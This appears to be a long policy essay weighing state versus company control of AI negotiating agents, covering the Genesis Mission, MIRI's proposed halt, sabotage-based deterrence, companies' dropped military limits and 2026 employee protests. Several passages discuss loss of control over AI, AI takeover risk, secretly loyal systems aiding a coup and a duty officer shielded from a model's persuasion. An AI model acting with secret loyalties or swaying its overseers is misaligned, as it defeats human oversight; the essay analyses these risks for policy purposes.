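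Broad ownership does not guarantee broad control. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder's share could carry 1,000. He also doesn't expect America's rivals to give up their own AI projects because they have the chance to invest, although they might pursue those projects less urgently. If those rivals' agents later faced American ones in a crisis, the rivals' shareholdings would give both sides something to lose, but the agents could still disagree about an acceptable deal.

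Bostrom acknowledges that AGI companies may find it harder than arms manufacturers to stay independent. Defence firms protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. An AI company that has vast profits and few employees, and that the public blames for destroying jobs, would be a tempting target. Very rapid progress would add to the pressure, because ordinary regulation could not keep up. Bostrom suggests that the company might then need regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives on site or a formal partnership with the state. His alternative to nationalization could therefore turn into soft nationalization just when the most important design decisions are being made.

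### The Genesis Mission

The US government does have a large AI programme of its own, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers and scientific data, and to use it to train models and create AI agents for research. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

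According to Tech Policy Press, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, provides general leadership, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, is responsible for carrying out the order. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM Research, directs the mission.

The government depends heavily on companies for its models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the first partners. In an interview for Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, Gil said that national laboratories bring expertise, data and facilities such as particle accelerators, while industry brings frontier models, computing power and speed. The laboratories also train their own models, including fast substitutes for slow physics simulations, but Gil aims to customize industry's frontier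 models for science.

The programme had grown considerably by late 2026. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that more than a dozen federal agencies were taking part and that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the team awards announced that summer. In November, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil had rejected claims that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

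*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a budget that is little more than a hundredth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The department's computing plans are more impressive. It expected a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips at each of two laboratories in 2026, and plans one of 100,000 for 2027. But Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are building the first two clusters.

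A government-led project with presidential backing still relies on companies to design its most capable models. The clearest sign of change is the department's interest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In May 2026, the start-up Reflection AI agreed to supply the national laboratories with models they could customize, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection had not yet released a frontier model to the public, so the department seems to have valued access to the weights more than a proven product. The company unveiled its first open model, Beam, in October (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026).

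In August the department went further and started an initiative to develop open-weight science models with companies, laboratories and universities, according to *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. If such a model had a disposition against making threats, it would still have it when it reached the laboratory, but the laboratory could try to train it out without asking the company.

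The Genesis Mission is still weak evidence of what a defence project would do. A physicist who wants a better fusion model has little reason to care how it bargains, so the department can leave that to the supplier. A ministry buying an AI negotiator would have strong views on how it should bargain.

### Why private ownership does not settle the question

The main reply to this case is that a state may need to control only a small part of an agent's design to decide how the agent behaves in a conflict. Bostrom describes how this already works in the arms industry. The US government usually owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, but it is their main buyer, decides which staff get security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners and places its own employees in their facilities. It can also use the Defense Production Act to make them fill its orders first. Private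 engineers do nearly all the design work on products whose purpose the government has chosen.

In the earlier example of two states that dispute a strait, one defence ministry could leave an AI company to choose the training data, build the model and teach it law, geography and logistics. The ministry might make only three demands: the agent must be willing to threaten a blockade, it must not reveal its limits to the other side, and it must not wait for human approval if communications fail. Those demands would take up only a few lines of a very long contract, but they could undo most of what the company had done to make the agent safer in a crisis.

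The reply also has limits, because officials can only demand what they think of and can test. They will probably notice if an agent refuses to issue an ultimatum, but they may not notice a slight tendency to accept losses in order to punish an opponent, or a habit of looking for a compromise before escalating. The company's choices on such points remain in place by default. The ministry might keep a surrogate goal, which redirects threats towards something harmless, if it sees the goal as protection, or remove the goal if it sees weakness.

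Soft nationalization therefore makes it less likely that the state will design the agents itself, which is the strong version of the return argument's first premise. It does much less to lower the likelihood of a weaker version, in which companies design the agents and the state overrules them on the few points that matter most for war.

### What would distinguish this view from the takeover view

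Much of the news about governments and AI companies fits both forecasts. Defence contracts, security clearances, small government stakes and reviews of new models could be all that soft nationalization involves, or they could be the first steps towards Aschenbrenner's project.

The kinds of new models that government laboratories train would be more informative. If companies will keep designing frontier systems, we would expect these laboratories to keep adapting other people's models or building specialized ones. A national laboratory training a general-purpose model as good as the best from OpenAI or Google would be strong evidence against that view. This is worth watching because a 100,000-chip cluster is planned for 2027, although a cluster devoted to fusion and materials research would prove little.

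If companies keep designing the systems, money and people should also move differently than they would under a government project. Companies have been giving the Genesis Mission computing credits, whereas Aschenbrenner's project would run on public money and bring the leading researchers together at one site. The company view would be supported if those researchers got clearances but stayed with competing employers, and weakened if officials took computing power away from commercial training runs.

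The strongest evidence would come after a serious shock, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing a frontier model. Proponents of soft nationalization expect the government to respond by adding another form of control, perhaps tighter security rules or military guards at data centres, while Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge at that point.

Finding out whether partial control is enough to displace developers would require reading the contracts. The important details are who writes the instructions on threats and escalation, whether the ministry can retrain the model, and what happens when the company refuses.

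## The case that government control would make conflict easier to prevent

A persuaded government can sign a treaty with a rival state and punish firms that break it, even if security establishments are harder to persuade than AI companies, as the return argument holds. Someone who wants to prevent conflict should therefore consider how much persuading a government or company would achieve, as well as how likely the attempt is to succeed.

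### What a government can offer

In the earlier example of two states that dispute a strait, both sides would be safer if each could check that the other had not locked its agent into a threat. An AI company can open its own systems to inspectors, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre that a foreign defence ministry runs, and it has little to offer the ministry in exchange for access. A government can offer access to its own systems in return, or looser export controls. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind themselves asked for a US-led coalition to set common standards.

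A single national project would also end the race between companies in the same country. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A government with one project could set a list of dangers that would require work to stop, without worrying that a domestic competitor would ignore it.

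Officials also answer to courts and voters. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI's "future must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If a mistake by a country's negotiating agent led to a war, voters could remove the government responsible, but they can't remove a company's board. This argument is weaker for secret programmes, because voters can't punish what they don't know about, and it hardly applies to autocracies.

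The last reason is security. In its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects one project to be harder to steal from than several, other things being equal, because it would have fewer separate systems to defend. Security also matters for bargaining, because a rival that stole an agent's weights could test threats on a copy until it found which ones work.

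### What a cautious state project would contain

Hastings-Woodhouse describes seven features that would make a centralized US government AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. The features are channels for urgent warnings, rules for pausing, a powerful board, independent auditors, a programme to verify treaties, a division for intelligence and crisis planning, and limits on automated research.

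Much of the plan aims to stop the project from losing control of its AI. Any technician could halt a training run through a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model and so could not be swayed by its arguments. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Before each new stage, the technical teams would have to give a civilian board positive evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, unlike the advice that scientists gave in 1945 on the use of the atomic bomb.

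Three parts of the plan bear directly on conflict between states:

- **Verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre. The laboratory would therefore work on chips that refuse to run without a licence, or to join a large cluster. This team would sit outside the secret core of the project, so foreign scientists could take part.
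- **Crisis planning.** Officials would prepare for an American pause, a rival's threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of a model and a coup from inside the project. If the United States had to pause, for example, it would tell China, show evidence of the danger if possible and propose a treaty.
- **A presidential pause.** The president could stop training during a diplomatic crisis, even if the engineers had found nothing wrong.

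Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the people who estimate China's progress to work separately from those who build the AI. Builders have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress, because it justifies going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less careful.

The plan includes little about how the project's agents should bargain. The board would judge technical safety, while the wider policy establishment would decide how to use AI strategically. An agent's willingness to threaten a blockade would probably count as strategy. If so, the experts best able to spot a spiteful disposition would have no vote on it. The plan would do more to prevent a war over AI development than to prevent a destructive negotiation between finished systems.

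### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, wants governments to go much further. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), starts from the view that building superintelligence any time soon would probably lead to human extinction. MIRI therefore wants countries to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would need to know where specialized AI chips are, monitor how people use them and enforce limits.

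Using the switch would begin a "halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier systems that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. MIRI thinks this could take decades. Countries could build the switch before agreeing on whether to use it. MIRI argues that even people who doubt the extinction risk should want the option, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and military instability.

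The agenda compares this path with three others and rates the danger of each.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

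These ratings are the judgements of one team with a strong view about extinction, but they still pose a problem for anyone who favours state control in general. MIRI wants far more government involvement than exists today, yet it rates a national project as more likely to cause a war than leaving AI to private companies. In its ratings, an agreement between states lowers the risk of war, and a government could seek one without owning an AI laboratory.

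The obvious difficulty is getting countries to agree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as skill at hacking. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. MIRI's proposal partly addresses this suspicion, since its purpose is monitoring and enforcement. It does less to address military demand, because a defence ministry that values a hacking agent would have to support the off switch before anyone could build it. MIRI also acknowledges that its proposal would be difficult to implement and would slow the benefits of AI.

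A halt would also leave older systems in use. Two ministries could still use agents that predate the moratorium to argue over the strait, and someone would still have to make those agents less likely to escalate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, think states can restrain one another without first agreeing on a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would endanger its rivals if it succeeded, and everyone if it lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and if governments expect this, they have little reason to start such a project.

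A rival would begin its sabotage quietly. Its spies might read a laboratory's internal messages and learn that the laboratory was about to hand its research over to AI. Hackers could then corrupt the training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default situation, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to bury.

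They still want governments to make it more stable. They propose that states tell each other what they would do at each step, build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. States would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. AI inspectors might eventually read secret code on site and report only whether the facility was breaking the rules. The most cooperative version would include joint off-switches, making it fairly similar to MIRI's proposal.

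*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some merit in the scheme, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down rather than speed them up, as a race does. But it warns of military escalation and doubts that sabotage could stop progress permanently. It also points out that if laboratories became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is much more dangerous to rely on.

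MIRI adds that laboratories would have to keep security within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments see what they were doing and interfere with it. This conflicts with the espionage argument for a state project. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to make laboratories secure against a superpower. They expect the attempt to take years, drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most US AI companies, and increase the risk of an attack.

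The scheme also depends on governments correctly guessing how close their rivals are to superintelligence and who, if anyone, has sabotaged their own training runs. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides sabotage. But that unpredictability could also lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

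### What governments were willing to agree on in 2026

The case for state control relies on governments using their power to make agreements, but a 2026 agreement on AI oversight weakens that case. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press members of the G20 group of large economies not to create new AI oversight bodies. Within days, all of them, including China and Russia, had backed an approach that favours existing regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). An international off switch would almost certainly need the kind of institution this approach discourages.

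Burnham is trying to get something more ambitious. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes how he offered Britain as an honest broker in September. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
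3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham promised that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He will host the following summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). Burnham thinks waiting until then would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is nevertheless putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists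 American reservations, Chinese ambitions and the tight timetable among the obstacles.

Even if every G20 member signed the compact, it would cover only part of the problem. Suppose a ministry orders its agent to threaten a blockade, and the agent does so. This satisfies the first guardrail, because the agent did what its users wanted and they could have stepped in at any time. The compact would help more if countries took "step in" to mean that a person must approve each ultimatum, but someone would have to persuade defence ministries to accept such a specific rule about agent design.

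Governments can also make agreements against one another. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains, and Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) was a hostile Chinese response. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described a similar split in July. The two governments that matter most did make some progress, since fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was cautious about the prospects of a slowdown but did not rule one out.

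In principle, states could avoid rival projects by building AGI together. Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but describes the work as unfinished and has no current plans to continue it.

### How a national project could make things worse

Forethought's note on a single Western project is the most careful comparison of the two arrangements. It finds the question very hard to settle, but tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

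Government control could ease or worsen the rivalry with China. If the United States pooled all its computing power in one project, it might gain a longer lead, which could give it time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by centralizing too, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, since it would have to explain why it was stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect China to treat an American project as a bid for permanent dominance, and they note that satellites could easily find the site.

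Forethought is similarly unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would be a more attractive target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and with more effort. Governments could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

Secrecy could make failures harder to discover. Rival companies have the expertise to examine each other's systems and a commercial reason to publicize faults, but a single project would remove those rivals. Staff could still complain internally, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that existing legal protections may not cover them. One statute protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is difficult to prove when experts disagree about whether the danger exists, so a fault such as an agent's slight tendency toward revenge might go unreported.

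The most serious worry is a coup, since sufficiently capable AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse illegal orders. Forethought thinks a single project would increase this danger in three ways. Its leaders could keep the best systems for themselves, because no competitor would force them to sell. They could more easily give the systems secret loyalties to particular people, because fewer outsiders would be able to detect them. And the project would be too close to the government for either to be much of a check on the other.

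Aschenbrenner, who feared a coup by a chief executive, used the same danger to argue for a state project. Both arguments imply that no small group should have exclusive control, but they differ on whether constitutional checks or competitors are the better protection. Forethought doubts that checks and balances would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. Competition might also fail to protect against a coup, because one company might pull far ahead of the rest.

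Forethought also suggests a compromise. The central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly less capable than its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Developers would keep some influence over how most agents behave in negotiations, while the state would hold the most capable system.

Forethought says it could be wrong if, for example, governments cannot regulate a race between companies, or if AI takeover is a much bigger risk than it believes. It puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. MIRI thinks the chance is far higher but also opposes a national project, so greater fear of AI does not necessarily lead to support for one.

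### One government or several companies

Most of these disputes are about whether a small chance of persuading a government is better than a larger chance of persuading several companies. The answer depends on whether persuading only some companies would help prevent conflict.

Suppose four companies supply all the advanced agents in a country, and a researcher has a method that makes agents less destructive in disputes. Each company will adopt it with probability 1/2. If the government controlled all four, it would adopt the method with probability 1/10. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

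If each of the four companies removes a quarter of the danger by adopting the method, the researcher can expect to remove half of it by working through companies, but only a tenth by working through the government. If the method is useless unless all four companies adopt it, and they decide independently, the chance that they all do is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, and the government becomes the better choice. In general, with *n* companies that each agree with probability *p*, a government that agrees with probability *q* is better when *q* is greater than *p* in the first case, and when *q* is greater than *pⁿ* in the second. If the companies copied one another, the chance that all four adopt the method would be well above 6%, reaching 50% if they always made the same choice.

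Training an agent not to be spiteful helps wherever someone does it, but a halt to AI development can fail if one laboratory carries on. Shared bargaining rules fall somewhere between, because each pair of companies that adopts compatible rules removes one source of failed negotiations. State control therefore has the greatest advantage in limiting the race to build AI, and a much smaller one for many of the changes to agent design that work on reducing AI conflict has focused on.

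The comparison also has to include the effects of failed persuasion. If two of four companies refuse, the other two still supply safer agents, whereas a government that refuses may give every agent under its control the same readiness to threaten. In this example, that would happen up to nine times out of ten.

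## The case that developers had little influence to lose

Working through AI companies helps only if companies keep to the safer designs they agree to, and if the agents that might come into conflict use those designs. Some people doubt that either condition held even before armed forces became important customers. Companies dropped inconvenient limits without a government ordering them to, and no American company decides how China's military agents behave. If these people are right, state control would remove very little of the benefit of working through companies, because there was little to begin with.

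### Four limits that companies dropped

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company had rewritten the policy and removed the general military ban, while still forbidding customers to develop or use weapons. OpenAI first said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, then added that it hoped to pursue some national security work. Verdict quotes its example, a project with the Pentagon research agency DARPA on cybersecurity tools for open-source software. OpenAI said the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. A narrow exception would have fixed that, so this reason doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the whole ban.

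Meta let anyone download its Llama models, but its acceptable use policy prohibited military work and espionage. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, announced that US defence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use the models. NDTV reported that Meta was making the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) argues, on partly patriotic and partly commercial grounds, that Llama would strengthen American security and that wider use would help American open models become the world standard before Chinese ones did.

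In February 2025, Google deleted its 2018 promises not to build weapons and not to build surveillance tools that violated international norms. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI* without mentioning the deletion. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead its development in a global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals that include national security. They kept a more general commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

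In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a different kind of limit in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since 2023, the policy had implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep those risks acceptably low. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

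The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because of its exception for less cautious rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say they had thought a real pause unlikely anyway, and that Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

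No government ordered any of these four changes, but governments seem to have influenced three of them by being attractive customers. OpenAI, Meta and Google all cited national security, and all three had defence work to gain. Their reversals therefore partly support the return argument. Anthropic's reversal is better evidence that developers had little influence to begin with, because the pressure it described came mainly from competitors.

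All four limits also required companies to give up something valuable. A company that bans military use loses contracts, and one that pauses may lose its lead. Training an agent not to be spiteful might require almost no sacrifice, so a company that abandons military bans and pauses could still do it. Companies also keep some limits that hurt their business. Three days after Anthropic published its new policy, the US defence secretary moved to exclude the company from defence procurement because it would not give up two restrictions on military use.

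### Chinese and European military AI

Suppose two states dispute a strait, and one ministry's agent runs on an American model while the other's runs on a Chinese model. A researcher who persuaded every American company to change its models would still affect only one side.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is already trying to use commercial models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found procurement documents that show the PLA adopting models such as DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight family. PLA experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from surveillance to command, although some institutions remain sceptical. Reuters, in a report published in The Jerusalem Post, said it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders that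 Cheung and Lau had collected.

Some of the demand goes beyond office work. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) describes a vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled that February, which runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 km/h. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. However, tenders and product launches are much weaker evidence of what soldiers use than of what an army wants.

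The Chinese state's control over the companies that make these models is harder to establish. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, Beijing encourages the PLA and state arms makers to work closely with civilian firms. CSET studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and identified 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it examined most closely reported no state ownership. The Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's study, notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi Jinping at a symposium in February 2025. None of this establishes that officials decide how DeepSeek trains its models. The PLA may not need the company's help, since anyone can download the weights.

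China's military may therefore depend on private developers' choices much as America's does. In principle, someone who persuaded DeepSeek's engineers to discourage spite in their models could change the agents that Chinese officers later use. But a Western researcher probably has fewer contacts there, and the Chinese government, which prizes military-civil fusion, might not welcome the attempt. It looks more promising to publish a training method that Chinese engineers would want to copy for commercial reasons than to lobby them.

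European armed forces also have their own suppliers. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, makes AI software for combat aircraft and builds strike drones. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, to build AI for defence. Helsing's market is armed forces, so it never had a ban on military work to abandon. Anyone who wants Helsing's agents to make fewer threats probably has to persuade its customers as well as the company.

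The value of influencing only one side depends on the kind of change made. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that each agent in the strait dispute has a 20% chance of escalating, independently of the other, and that either can start a war. The chance of war is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If a new training method cuts the American agent's chance of escalating to 5%, the risk falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. If both agents had the method, the risk would be about 10%. Changing one agent therefore achieves nearly half the reduction that changing both would.

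Other changes work much less well when only one side makes them. A shared bargaining rule achieves nothing until the second side adopts it. And if the Chinese ministry learned that the American agent would accept almost any loss to avoid escalation, the ministry might make threats more often, so a change that looks safe on one side could raise the risk of war.

### What open weights do to a developer's control

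A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block some of them and cut off a customer. If it publishes the weights, a ministry can copy them to a computer with no outside connection, where the company can't see or filter the ministry's requests. The ministry can also retrain the model, for instance by rewarding it for carrying out orders it would previously have refused.

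The usage policy then becomes a licence, which the company can hardly enforce abroad. Days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an older version of Llama to develop military applications, despite Meta's ban on military use. A licence is unlikely to deter a foreign army, though it could still deter Lockheed Martin, which Meta can sue in an American court.

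Authorized users already retrain open-weight models routinely. Clegg describes how the contractor Scale AI adapted Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Retraining still starts from the developer's original training. A developer that wants to influence military agents through open weights has to do so before release, because it cannot recall or correct the copies afterwards.

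Open weights also let the other state download the same model and test thousands of threats on it without stealing anything. It can check the model for spiteful tendencies too, which might make a promise of restraint easier to believe. But it can't tell whether the ministry has retrained its own copy, so inspecting the public version offers little assurance about the agent used in the negotiation.

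Publishing a model's weights complicates the claim that developers have little influence. The developer gives up nearly all control over later use, but its training choices spread across borders, including to armies that would never have signed a contract with the company. A good disposition in a popular open model might therefore reach more military agents than one in a closed model, although the developer could not stop others from removing it.

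### Google and Project Maven

The best reply to this case is that staff have changed a company's policy on military work before. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's leaders resisted at first but then decided not to renew the contract, and that the company became wary of defence work in general. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance to the same protest.

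The employees won against their own company's commercial interest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers decide everything. Google kept the pledge for more than six years, longer than chatbots have been a mass product.

The protest had much less effect on Project Maven. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). An effort to keep a technology from an army fails if even one capable supplier agrees to provide it, and at least two did. The protest changed who did the work and perhaps how soon, but did not stop it.

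### Employee pressure in 2026

Employees tried again when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse to provide AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. In March, more than 30 of their colleagues, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The company was challenging its designation as a supply-chain risk, a US legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The employees who filed the brief warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI.

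Anthropic won in one court and lost in another, and it is hard to say how much the brief affected either result. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from employees of the two companies alongside others from retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. The appeals court in Washington still ruled against Anthropic in September. The brief shows that researchers at rival companies can act together on military AI within days. Developers would need that kind of solidarity to agree on shared bargaining rules, but the brief does not show that the researchers' employers would follow them.

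OpenAI made the clearest concession. It had signed its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's negotiations breaking down. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the contract, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers protested at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the concession was due to the staff.

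The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon a day later.

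Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner reports that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, that a lunch with Dean achieved nothing, and that nobody evaluated the contract framework Turner had drafted. Turner also raises the objection that the Pentagon would have refused such a framework even if Google had adopted it. If so, persuading Google would have put the company in Anthropic's position, and the military's other suppliers would have done the work.

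Staff have less bargaining power than they did in 2018. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers, and that the company had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, and that the one company that refused them lost its government business. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain sought union recognition over military work, according to Fortune (2026). Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined voluntary recognition but agreed to mediated talks.

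Ethical objections still have some influence when Google would have to build a weapon itself. The Next Web reports that Google left a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. This fits Google's 2025 principles, under which it considers whether a project needs custom research or uses general-purpose technology. Staff may therefore have more say over products built for the military than over military access to Gemini, Google's main family of models. If ministries adapt general models to negotiate for them, influence over military products is less useful for reducing conflict than influence over access to general models.

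Meanwhile, some of the people who might have been most receptive to the protesters' concerns are leaving the companies in protest. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over its military contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report of several other departures. Engineers who resign publicly may embarrass a company, but they can no longer propose changes to its next training run.

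These campaigns are also weak evidence about whether companies would accept conflict-reducing training. The employees wanted to decide who could use their models and for what, but a proposal to make agents less spiteful wouldn't necessarily lose the company any customers. It might need only a few colleagues who run the training and a manager who doesn't object.

### What this would mean for the return argument

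State control can't take away more influence than developers had. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of getting a company to keep a costly limit on its agents. Even if a defence ministry takes over and ignores the researcher, the chance falls by only five percentage points. The return argument's claim that security establishments are hard to persuade would still be correct, but the original plan would have been failing mostly because of competition, commercial incentives and foreign developers.

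Anthropic argued that one company could not meet the strictest safety requirements alone. One way to deal with that is a rule that binds every company, so researchers needed government support from the beginning, not just as a fallback for when companies lose control. Keeping the state out of the laboratories would preserve the competition that makes such limits so hard to keep.

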